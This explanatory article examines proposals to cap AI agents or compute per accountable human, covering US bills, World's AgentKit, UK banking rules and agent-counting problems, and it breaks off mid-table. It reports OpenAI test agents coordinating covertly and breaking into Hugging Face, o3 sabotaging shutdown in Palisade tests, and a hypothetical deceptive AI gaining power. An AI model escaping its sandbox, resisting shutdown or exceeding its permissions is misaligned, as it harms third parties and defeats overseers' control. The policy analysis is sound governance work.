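# Limits on AI agents or computing power per accountable human, and how they could be enforced

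## What a cap per accountable human is and who has proposed one

A cap per accountable human is a possible rule for governing artificial intelligence that would limit how many AI agents a person or firm could run, or how much computing power they could use, based on the number of people accountable for them. An accountable human is a named natural person who is legally responsible for what a set of agents does and has the authority to stop them. The rule exists as an idea and in scattered parts, which appear in bills before the US Congress, in the identity checks and usage meters that technology companies already run, and in much older law, such as the banking rules that tie a bank's lending to its capital.

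An AI agent is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model handles text in tokens, small pieces often shorter than a word, and the companies that sell access to models bill by the token. Because a model only produces text, a developer makes an agent by adding ordinary software that treats some of the output as commands, for example to open a file, search the web or send a payment. The software carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The agent chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

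An AI agent may be able to start other agents. For example, a coding agent repairing a large program might start a dozen sub-agents and give each one a file. The agent that a person starts directly is the root agent. Its sub-agents may start sub-agents of their own, forming a tree. The person typed one instruction and may never learn how many agents it started.

All of this uses compute, the calculation that runs the model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, or in hours of use of a specialised chip. Most users do not own the chips and reach the model through an API (application programming interface). The user's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's data centre runs the model and returns the answer, and the provider charges the tokens to the account whose key came with the request. Some developers publish their models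 for anyone to download, and users who run these on their own or rented chips send no requests to a model provider.

An agent is a series of requests, so an inspector has nothing physical to count, and the thousandth agent costs no more to start than the first. Employers have to find, train and pay each new worker, which limits how many they hire. That limit is very weak for agents, and a cap would replace it with a legal one.

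### The rule as an inequality

Write N for the number of counted units (agents, agent-hours, computing operations or whatever else the rule adds up), H for the number of accountable humans and k for the limit. The rule is then

N / H ≤ k, or equally N ≤ k × H.

The second form also covers the case where H is zero: a firm with nobody to answer for its agents may run none. A firm at its limit needs another 1/k of a person for each extra agent, so the cap works partly as a tax whose rate depends on k. If employing someone willing to answer for agents costs $100,000 a year, the rule adds $10,000 a year to the cost of each extra agent when k is 10, and $100 when k is 1,000.

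Each of the three terms needs a definition, and the definitions the legislator picks can determine whether a firm complies. For example, a firm with four accountable humans and a k of 10 has a ceiling of 40 agents. Suppose it runs 30 root agents, each of which has started 20 sub-agents. If the rule counts only root agents, the ratio is 7.5 and the firm complies. If the rule counts every agent, N is 630 and the ratio is 157.5, almost 16 times the limit. If three of the four humans are junior staff who signed a form and have no means of stopping anything, H falls to one, and the root agents alone are three times the limit.

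Each term also needs proof. For N, someone has to keep a record that an inspector can trust. A firm can leave agents out of its own list. A provider's billing data are harder to falsify, but they record tokens, which do not convert neatly into a number of agents. For H, the firm must show that its accountable humans exist, have agreed to the role and can actually stop the agents, and that no other firm counts the same people. For k, the regulator has to explain why it chose, say, 10 rather than 100.

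### Why anyone would want such a rule

The most familiar argument for a cap is that a person can follow only so many agents, and beyond some number is in charge in name only. The management scholar Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts that number at "perhaps fewer than ten". His best-known example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an environment it believed was isolated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the break-in. Checking each message and file for thirty seconds would have taken one person some 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks.

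One reply is that software could monitor the agents instead. Davenport cites a Google DeepMind article that predicts agents will monitor one another, and he notes its admission that nobody yet knows how this will work. If someone solves that problem, limited human attention becomes a much weaker reason for a low k.

A different argument is that when an agent does damage, the injured party needs someone to hold liable. *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, compared agents to cars. He said a car on the road must have a licence plate, insurance and some way to tell "who's behind the wheel and who's responsible", and that agents have none of these. Agents can enter an organisation's network through an employee, a supplier or bought-in software without the organisation knowing. The law professor Ellen Goodman adds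 in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that when many agents interact, investigators cannot trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible.

Yet the comparison with cars supports a register better than it supports a ratio, since a haulage company may own ten thousand plated lorries. Moving from a rule that every agent needs a named person to a rule that each person may have only k agents requires a further premise. The premise is that someone accountable for a million agents is in practice accountable for none, because she could not have known what they were doing and could not pay for the damage they caused. Compulsory insurance, which Gottheimer's own comparison includes, would address the inability to pay by compensating victims without limiting how many agents anyone runs.

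The most far-reaching argument is that AI could concentrate power, because large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people, and people can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. With an AI workforce, a small group could work on that scale without having to convince anyone that the work was acceptable. The profile applies the same argument to coups, which until now have needed many people to support and help organise them.

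80,000 Hours does not propose a cap per person, but one would act directly on this mechanism by requiring some humans again. An AI workforce the size of the Manhattan Project's would need 13,000 accountable humans if each could answer for 10 agents, and 130 if each could answer for 1,000. However, 130 well-paid signatories might not refuse anything they were asked to do. Counting agents also misses part of the danger, because some are far more capable than others. 80,000 Hours expects the largest gains to go to those with access to the best systems, including models that companies use but never release, and ten agents running on such systems may be worth more than ten thousand ordinary ones. The organisations it has in mind include governments, which would have to enforce the cap against themselves.

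These arguments support different caps. A cap meant to keep agents under human attention should count the agents running at once, include in H only people who actually watch them, and raise k as monitoring software improves. A cap meant to limit owners' power should count the total work agents do and combine the totals of companies under the same control. It should keep k fixed even as monitoring improves, because software that watches agents for their owner doesn't restrain the owner. A cap based on liability should depend on how much harm an agent could do and how much the person liable could pay.

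### The nearest proposals

Davenport comes closest in spirit to proposing such a cap, but his proposal is not a ratio. He has co-written a book on agents and does not object to them as such, but he wants large swarms outlawed. His examples include the 10,000 or so agents that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He holds that above ten or so agents "no human or group of them" could keep track, and if that is right, hiring more supervisors does not help. He would have forbidden OpenAI's swarm even if the company had named 1,000 accountable people, which would have satisfied a cap with a k of 10.

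The arithmetic supports Davenport on this point. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs. If 120 supervisors each oversee ten agents, each supervisor covers 45 pairs, for a total of 5,400. More than 99 per cent of the possible pairs therefore link agents that answer to different people. OpenAI had meant the agents in the Hugging Face case to work individually, and the trouble began when they found a way to communicate. A cap per human would still allow communication between different people's agents unless a second rule governed which agents may exchange messages. Davenport offers the figure of ten as his own judgement, without a study to support it, and he does not define a swarm or say who would enforce the ban.

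Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (LLM stands for large language model), would instead cap how much agency a single system may have. They divide agency into preference rigidity, which is how consistently a system keeps to its preferences across tasks; independent operation, which is how far it proceeds without checking with a human; and goal persistence, which is how hard it keeps trying to reach a goal when its first attempts fail. They treat all three as distinct from intelligence, so a very capable system could have little agency.

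Their method would measure agency inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from those numbers. Earlier researchers had used probes to find and adjust a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social standing. Boddy and Joseph would instead train probes on the dimensions of agency. Suppose h is the list of numbers at some layer and v is the direction in it that a probe has linked to goal persistence. The system replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength of the push, and a controller adjusts α until a second probe's reading matches the level someone has set on a scale from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

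With such a dial, regulators could require tests before release and set lower limits for sensitive uses, and insurers could use it to set premiums. Regulators could also set a maximum above which nobody may develop or deploy a system, which Boddy and Joseph liken to emission standards and to proposed international caps on training compute. They report no experiment and state that the approach still needs empirical validation. The maximum would not limit the number of agents, so one person could run a million, each just below it. The measurement could still serve as a risk weight in a per-human cap, so that an agent that scored high for independent operation would use up more of its owner's allowance than one that keeps stopping to ask. However, only someone with access to the model's internals could take the measurement, which rules out ordinary API customers.

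Two 2026 bills in Congress deal with finding agents and identifying who is behind them. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, to publish standards for discovering, verifying and controlling agents within a year of enactment. An organisation that followed them would keep tamper-proof logs of what agents did and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", a phrase Sam Sabin (2026) quotes in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. It would also verify who built and who operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word, and be able to revoke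 any agent's access at any time. Sabin notes that most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal agencies and companies that want federal contracts would be under pressure to comply.

As its sponsors describe it, the bill doesn't limit how many agents anyone may run, and Lawler has said that it "isn't about stopping AI". The inventory would supply part of N, but it covers the agents on an organisation's own systems, whoever sent them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would be listed in Hugging Face's inventory, but a cap would have to count them as OpenAI's. Verifying each agent's operator could make that possible, but only if many organisations' inventories were combined in a common register, which the sponsors don't describe.

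The AI AGENT Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, goes further on registration and covers a much narrower field: consumers who send agents to shop, post or manage their accounts on large online platforms. Under the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), every user of a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers could appoint "1 or more" agents, and the provisions on appointing them set no maximum. The main duties would be these:

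- Anyone who operates or offers such an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, before the agent uses a platform's interface. This includes a user who runs an agent purely for herself. The FTC may accept self-attestation, and it or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
- The agent must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and produce them on request.
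- The agent may not hand its authority to another entity, or to an AI system that another entity operates, without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation. Whoever receives the authority takes on the same duties.

The draft comes close to a cap in one place, where it lets a platform set reasonable thresholds for the frequency and volume of an agent's requests, and charge fees or impose usage limits beyond them in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. These provisions limit quantity, but the platform sets the limits, and they apply to the agent's provider and don't depend on the number of humans. The registrant can also be a company rather than a natural person. The restriction on handing over authority does not seem to cover sub-agents that a provider starts on its own systems.

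Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that takes control of the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Such an agent would bypass the separate entrance where a platform could check its registration. Goodman doubts that the records can yet serve their purpose, because current techniques cannot produce a reliable account of what an agent did and why. She takes Warner's decision to publish a discussion draft first as a tacit admission of this.

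Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As of December 2026, neither this bill nor the Stop Rogue AI Act appears to have moved beyond introduction. Both lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

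No jurisdiction is known to have set or formally proposed a numerical ratio of AI agents to accountable humans. This finding is provisional for China, where a ministry's guidance or a technical standard could contain such a ratio that foreign coverage has missed. Some online services limit accounts per verified person, but those limits apply to customers and don't establish who is accountable for agents.

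## Establishing who the accountable human is

A cap gives firms a reason to stretch the definition of an accountable human. The definition would need about six tests to withstand this pressure, even though H looks easier to count than N because people have names, bodies and tax records.

| Test | Whom it excludes | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|
| Natural person | Companies, trusts and AI systems | Civil records or a biometric check |
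| Identified | Anonymous account holders, whom nobody can sue | A passport check, with the name kept on file |
| Unique | One person counted twice under two names or accounts | A shared register of identity numbers or biometric codes |
| Informed | Staff whom the firm listed without telling them | A signed acceptance describing the agents and the liability |
| Able to stop the agents | People without the authority or the technical access | A shutdown drill |
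| Not already counted for others | A professional signatory who serves twenty firms | A register to which every firm reports |

The natural-person test differs from much of the writing on AI accountability. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, says at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, and it counts corporations as human entities. That makes sense for compensation, since a company usually has more money than any of its employees. It does not work for a per-person limit, because a founder can register ten more companies without finding ten more people. Some companies may soon have no people running them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) mention a bill before Argentina's Congress for companies that only agents would operate.

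A cap also needs a rule that assigns each agent to one party, because several parties may share responsibility for what the agent does. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer (the company that built the product around the model) could have made the agent ask before paying, and the user could have done the shopping herself, so each can blame the others. If all three could register a person for the same agent, that agent would add three accountable humans, and the cap would be three times as loose as it appears. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the right party varies. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses it, and on the app's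 developer if consumers buy it as a personal diagnostic tool.

"Informed" may mean only that the person knew the legal risk when she signed, which a form can prove, or it may mean that she knows what each agent is doing today. Under the second meaning, the limits of human attention enter the rule through H as well as k. Whether she can stop the agents is easier to check, but stopping them takes both authority and access. A trainee may not be allowed to use the stop button, and a director may not know where it is. An inspector could test for both by asking the person to halt a set of agents within five minutes.

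### Employees or named supervisors

Suppose a firm has 200 staff, eight of whom are named supervisors of its 500 agents, and k is 10. If H includes everyone on the payroll, the firm's ratio is 2.5 and it could quadruple its fleet to 2,000 agents. If H includes only the named supervisors, the ratio is 62.5 and the limit is 80 agents, so the firm must either shut down 420 agents or appoint 42 more supervisors.

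A legislator could make the two ceilings equal by setting k at 0.4 for the payroll count, but the two rules would still give the firm different incentives. Under a payroll count with a k of 10, each dismissal lowers the firm's ceiling by ten agents, so the cap also protects jobs. Dismissing 100 people would halve the ceiling. Under a supervisor count, the firm could dismiss all 192 employees who don't supervise agents and keep its 80 agents.

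The payroll count also favours companies that already employ many people for other reasons. A supermarket chain with 100,000 cashiers and shelf-stackers could run a million agents that none of them knew about. Those employees would fail the tests of being informed and being able to stop the agents. They might still matter to someone who wants a cap to keep power dispersed, since that argument relies on people who can refuse. But cashiers can refuse only work that they handle themselves.

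Counting supervisors fits the purpose of the rule better but is easier to abuse. The easiest way for the firm to add 42 supervisors is to change 42 job titles, and supervision in name only is a familiar problem in older professions. The limit also depends on whether supervisors must be on duty to count. Eight people on 40-hour weeks supply 320 hours of supervision, and a week has 168 hours, so on average fewer than two of them are on duty at any moment. If only those on duty count, the firm can keep about 19 agents running around the clock. With the same k, the firm's ceiling is therefore 2,000, 80 or 19 agents, depending on how the law defines H.

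### AgentKit, a working limit per person

World, an identity network that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, already offers a way to limit use per human. It relies on a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential, which does not reveal who the person is. World calls its version World ID. In March 2026, as PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports, it announced a test version of AgentKit, a set of software tools with which people can delegate their World ID to AI agents. One of the services that accept it is the search company Exa, whose documentation, Exa's *World AgentKit*, describes the check. From the eye to the counter, it goes like this:

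1. The person visits an Orb, a device that photographs the eyes and face. By World's own account, which Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes, the Orb turns the images into an iris code and checks that the person has never verified before. It then sends the encrypted images to her phone and deletes its own copy.
2. She creates a digital wallet for the agent, which consists of a private key and a public address. The agent signs messages with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the address.
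3. She scans a QR code with World's app to register the address. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows she holds a valid World ID without showing whose it is. AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain, then records the agent's address beside an anonymous identifier, the humanId.
4. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa answers with a demand for payment and a short text, which the agent signs and returns.
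5. Exa checks the signature, looks up the address in AgentBook and finds the humanId. If that human still has free requests, Exa runs the search and charges it to her counter.

Exa gives each human 100 free searches and 100 free requests for web page contents a month, shared across all her agents. She can't increase this allowance by starting more agents, which is essential for a per-human cap. Exa counts requests, so it does not have to decide what an agent is or how many there are.

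World's AgentKit builds on x402, a Coinbase standard that lets software pay for access on its own, but World limits access by person rather than relying on price. A research engineer at the World Foundation told DefiLlama, a site that covers cryptocurrency projects, that payment deters spam, but agents with enough money can still take all of something scarce, such as concert tickets, unless the system counts distinct humans.

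Exa's limit, however, applies only to free use. Once the allowance is gone, the agent can pay in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A customer with an ordinary API key skips the check. Browserbase, a company that rents web browsers to agents, also serves paying agents that don't prove a human is behind them. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, these agents get a standard browser, while agents with proof get one that anti-bot systems recognise. A legal cap would require a service to refuse requests beyond the limit, whatever the agent offered to pay. It would also need a total across services, because Exa's counter covers only use of Exa.

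World tried a stricter limit in a sale of 500 "Human in the Loop" hats. According to the crypto news outlet Unchained, each verified human could get only one hat, and agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and completed the order. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and creating extra agents did not make anyone eligible for extra hats.

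*I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* describes a purchase by a developer in Kyoto who writes under the name bykamo. He created a key for his agent, registered it with his World ID and had the agent request a discount code, which made a $100 hat free, including shipping. The end of the code matched the end of the anonymous identifier from his registration. He could not see the shop's server, but he guessed that it calculates the code from the identifier, so that every agent he registered would receive the same code. If he is right, the limit comes from this calculation and does not depend on a list of past buyers that someone could lose or alter.

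The trial is good evidence that a service can limit people to one item each without learning their names. But a free hat gives people much less reason to cheat than the right to run another ten agents would.

Uniqueness is also only one of the six tests. AgentKit did not require bykamo to pay attention. He could have registered his agent and slept while it ordered the hat. Nor does AgentKit establish authority over the agent. The registration command takes the agent's address, and none of the steps he describes would have stopped him from registering somebody else's agent. Whoever held that agent's private key could then have shopped as if bykamo stood behind the purchase. AgentKit also doesn't identify who is legally responsible. The humanId is anonymous by design, and Browserbase advertises that its users need no account or identity check, so someone harmed by such an agent would learn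 that a unique human had backed it but would not know whom to sue.

### Iris scans and rented identities

The uniqueness check has brought World into conflict with privacy regulators in several countries. Colombia's data protection authority ordered World's data operations to close in October 2025 and rejected the companies' appeal in June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. The authority found failures in consent, transparency, complaint handling and security, and ordered the companies to delete the iris codes. The Philippine privacy commission also issued a cease-and-desist order to Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World. The commission held that paying people for iris scans was undue influence and that collecting the scans was "excessive and not necessary" for proving that someone is human, according to GMA News' *NPC orders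 Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, issued a precautionary warning on 13 February 2026, days before World planned to reopen in Barcelona. PPC Land notes that it was neither a fine nor a finding of a violation. The company had argued that it does not process biometric data in the legal sense, because it does not aim to identify anyone. The agency replied in its *Advertencia* (2026) that European law also covers data that allow or confirm unique identification, and that World uses the iris code to confirm that a person is unique. It doubted that users fully control their data when they can access the data only through the company's app. It added that the company must consider methods without biometrics, and must choose the least intrusive method where several work equally well.

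The AEPD also distinguishes between comparing one face with one stored template, as a phone does when it recognises its owner, and identification, which compares one person with many. The phone's template need never leave the phone, whereas the agency considers that identification usually needs a much stronger justification. This matters for a cap because a uniqueness check has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, which is impossible if each template is kept only on its owner's phone and nothing else is added. World uses multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a fragment of the data and perform the comparison together without any of them seeing a whole code. World told the AEPD that this anonymises the data once they leave the Orb, but the agency was not satisfied that the company's paperwork had dealt with the risks.

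A cap on firms could probably avoid most of this trouble. Iris codes make it possible to prove that people are distinct while keeping them anonymous, but an accountable human has to be identifiable anyway. A regulator who has her name and tax number can check whether she appears twice. The case for biometrics is stronger for private users, because a government might want to limit them without keeping a list of everyone who runs an agent.

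Besides the Orb, World offers two weaker checks, a selfie and a check of government identity documents, and each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October 2026 only the Orb could prove that someone is a unique person, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The World engineer told DefiLlama that later versions of AgentKit would also accept passports with a chip. A person with two nationalities could then count as two humans unless the system linked her passports to each other or to her iris. A law that relied on such credentials would have to specify the level of proof, or each provider could choose its own H.

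No check at enrolment prevents a person from selling the credential afterwards. In May 2023, before World launched under its earlier name, Worldcoin, a Chinese outlet reported that World credentials were on sale for as little as $30. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) adds that the project acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures. The price may have changed since. If a $30 credential counted as an accountable human under a limit of k = 10 agents per human, a firm would pay $3 once for each extra agent, compared with $10,000 a year if it hired someone for $100,000.

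People who sell their credentials would probably be poor. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to paying for iris scans for this reason. It repeats a remark by a Nairobi bus terminal worker who had heard there was money to be made at an Orb: "Right now life isn't easy." A cap would make such a person's credential more valuable and, if it came with real liability, would make the seller answerable for agents she had never seen. Company law has long had a similar problem with paid nominees, but there enforcement can at least start from a named person.

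### Names that a court, an employer or a regulator can reach

Hadfield and colleagues propose a middle way between anonymity and a public register. The proposal came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent would register with a third party, which would link it to its principal, the legal person on whose behalf it acts. The agent would then receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to the principal. A website could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent is allowed to do. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only through due process, after an agent had caused harm.

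This would fix AgentKit's main defect for liability, since an injured party could get a name. It would also make counting harder for everyone except the registry, because "pairwise" means that the same person has a different identifier at each service. Suppose someone runs 30 agents, ten at each of three providers, under a cap of ten. Each provider sees one pseudonym with ten agents and concludes that she complies. Only the registry can see all 30. AgentBook appears to hold one identifier per human for every service, so services could add up their counts, but they could also follow her agents from site to site. The pairwise design is therefore better for enforcing a cap, provided the registry does the counting and refuses the eleventh agent. If there are several registries, they would have to compare their records.

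Two features of the proposal would have to change to support a cap. First, Hadfield and colleagues leave the checks optional to avoid friction, though they want stricter ones for risky acts such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. The checks would have to be mandatory, because an agent that never has to show an identifier would not be counted. Second, the principal may be a company, so a court order could reveal only a corporate name. The registry would have to require a named natural person, and that person's consent, at enrolment.

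Software that companies use to manage employees' accounts has begun to do something similar. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents entries in the company directory, much like those of staff, and requires a sponsor for each. The sponsor answers for why the agent exists and whether it should continue, while an owner handles the technical administration. If a sponsor leaves, the company can have the role pass to the sponsor's manager so that no agent is left without a sponsor. The employer knows exactly who each sponsor is, which World cannot tell Exa.

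But Microsoft designed sponsorship for routine administration. A sponsor can be a group, and naming a group of 30 people does little to establish who is responsible. The sponsor and owner roles are separate, so the person who answers for an agent may not be the person with the technical means to change it, though a firm could appoint the same person to both. The directory covers one organisation, so it cannot show whether a sponsor also answers for agents elsewhere. Sponsorship also does not make an employee liable to anyone outside the firm. For a cap, the directory would be most useful as a record that links every agent to a name, to which the law could then attach duties.

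The United Kingdom assigns such duties to named people in finance. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. A firm must get the regulator's approval before someone takes a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of operations, and must file a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm then breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

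Having a regulator vet senior managers, as in banking, comes closest to meeting the six tests. The senior manager is a natural person who knows what she is responsible for and normally has the authority to stop things. Because the regulator keeps the register, it can see whether she holds posts at several firms. The process is slow and expensive, so it suits a few people at the top of a bank better than thousands of supervisors of agents.

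Regulators have also used the regime to penalise a manager when software built by others failed. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built and run by a supplier, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank oversaw the supplier properly, and in particular that he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. Someone who answers for AI agents would be in much the same position, with a model provider in place of the supplier.

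The Senior Managers Regime does not cap how many staff or systems one manager may be responsible for. In principle it could still limit the number, because a manager who faces a personal fine has reason to refuse responsibility for 10,000 agents she cannot keep track of. Her incentive to refuse depends on how likely she thinks a fine is, and British regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime.

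## Counting agents that create other agents

An inspector can check a firm's list of accountable humans against real people to see whether the firm has padded it. Agents are hard to count even when everyone is honest, because nothing in the software marks where one agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030.

A householder accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection, and others consult an analysis service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points, while the Alexa that runs the house coordinates with the other agents. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home's internet traffic has been going through other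 people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents, which stopped running long ago, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that maintains it only relays what users supply. According to the logs, something identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it.

The 18 Claudes could count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. The Qwens could count as separate agents or as extensions of whatever sent them.

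### Why an agent has no natural boundary

Counting machines, models or memories doesn't give a definite number of agents. A single conversation with a model can move between chips in different data centres. One model can run any number of conversations at once, and one job can combine models from several companies. Counting separate memories seems more promising, but the count becomes ambiguous when someone copies an agent. The copy may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies share the same past, neither has a better claim to be the original.

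Agents also change while they run. Arbel and colleagues compare them to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced at sea. An agent may receive an updated model, new instructions and new memories, with no obvious moment at which the old agent ends.

Merging results also hides agents. Anthropic says that a sub-agent in its coding tool, Claude Code, works separately and returns only a summary to the agent that started it. If that agent combines ten summaries into one answer, the answer does not show how many agents contributed.

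A legal definition of "agent" would only partly solve the problem. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a system an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. This excludes a chatbot that answers once, but doesn't settle whether a loop that starts ten others is one agent or eleven. Hadfield and colleagues say that a workable identifier must follow an agent's genealogy as it splits, copies itself or merges, and must suit agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

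### Tying acts to people and telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties each act of an AI to a human principal, from thick identification, which tells the agents themselves apart. Thick identification does this by sorting them into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

Thin identification resembles the checks that banks make on their customers, and people will obstruct it for similar reasons. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does, so even careful users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company.

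The case for thick identification is that humans can't prevent everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish AI agents too. They argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid an act if the penalty would set back its goals. But the penalty has to fall on the right agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty. If the twins don't mind which of them succeeds, only punishing both will work. Choosing an effective penalty therefore requires knowing which AIs share goals.

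A cap needs thin identification because the regulator has to know whose total each agent belongs to. Thick identification would be a poor basis for that total because it groups agents by their goals, so any number of copies pursuing the same end would count as one agent. The roughly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face might have counted as one. A swarm would also get a lower count the better it cooperated, which is the opposite of what a limit on power requires.

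Goals are also hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. When Palisade told models that the computer held "the only copy of you", those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. If so, two swarms with the same structure could contain different numbers of agents in the thick sense, depending on how each model regards its copies.

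### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would make the counting unnecessary. The Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give an AI manager a private cryptographic key, and the law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried a signature made with that key or with a token derived from it. In the home-network story, the manager could give one copy of Claude a token for inspecting settings, another a token for spending up to $100, and the Qwens a token for looking at nearby routers and taking notes. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public registry without needing to know whether two tokens belonged to the same agent.

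If something went wrong, investigators could trace the token to the master key, the A-corp and its owner, which would provide thin identification. Thick identification is supposed to emerge by itself. An AI needs money and compute to do almost anything, and the A-corp holds both, so its manager has reason to give wide authority only to AIs that share its goals. If the manager chooses badly, the A-corp loses its assets and disappears. The surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with stable goals, which the law could deter by threatening their property. In an online simulation built by Arbel and colleagues, language models responded to legal penalties, but the larger prediction about how A-corps would organise themselves is untested.

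They answer three objections:

- **The proposal treats software as if it had feelings.** They reply that it requires only that agents behave as if they pursue goals, and that they claim nothing about fear or desire.
- **A deceptive AI could behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful.** They reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that in an A-corp the law could at least see them and confiscate them. A lawful way to gain resources would also make going rogue less attractive. They concede that A-corps alone cannot solve the problem, and the reply fails if the AI becomes too powerful for a court to reach.
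- **A-corps could take over the economy.** They ask what the alternative would be, since the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could demand licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record. This assumes that voters keep enough power to impose such rules.

That licence is the closest thing to a cap in the proposal. A limit of ten A-corps per person would hardly restrict the number of agents, because one A-corp could contain a single agent or a million. Arbel and colleagues consider the opposite danger, that AIs might create a new A-corp for every copy, and think registration and capital costs would discourage it. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

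An A-corp's owner might not be an accountable human either. She would be identifiable, but the A-corp is designed to run without continuous human oversight, and by default she could lose only what she had invested. Courts could hold her liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. They warn that legal personhood could let people escape liability by moving it to an agent.

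### Five ways to count the same hour

A cap on agents has to pick a unit that an inspector can measure, even if the unit is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that in one hour a person runs two root agents. Each starts ten sub-agents that work for six minutes and then end, and it does this five times. The two root agents run for the whole hour. This produces the following counts:

| Counted unit | What it adds up | Count | Cap of 10 | Cap of 20 |
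|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root agents | Agents the person started directly | 2 | Pass | Pass |
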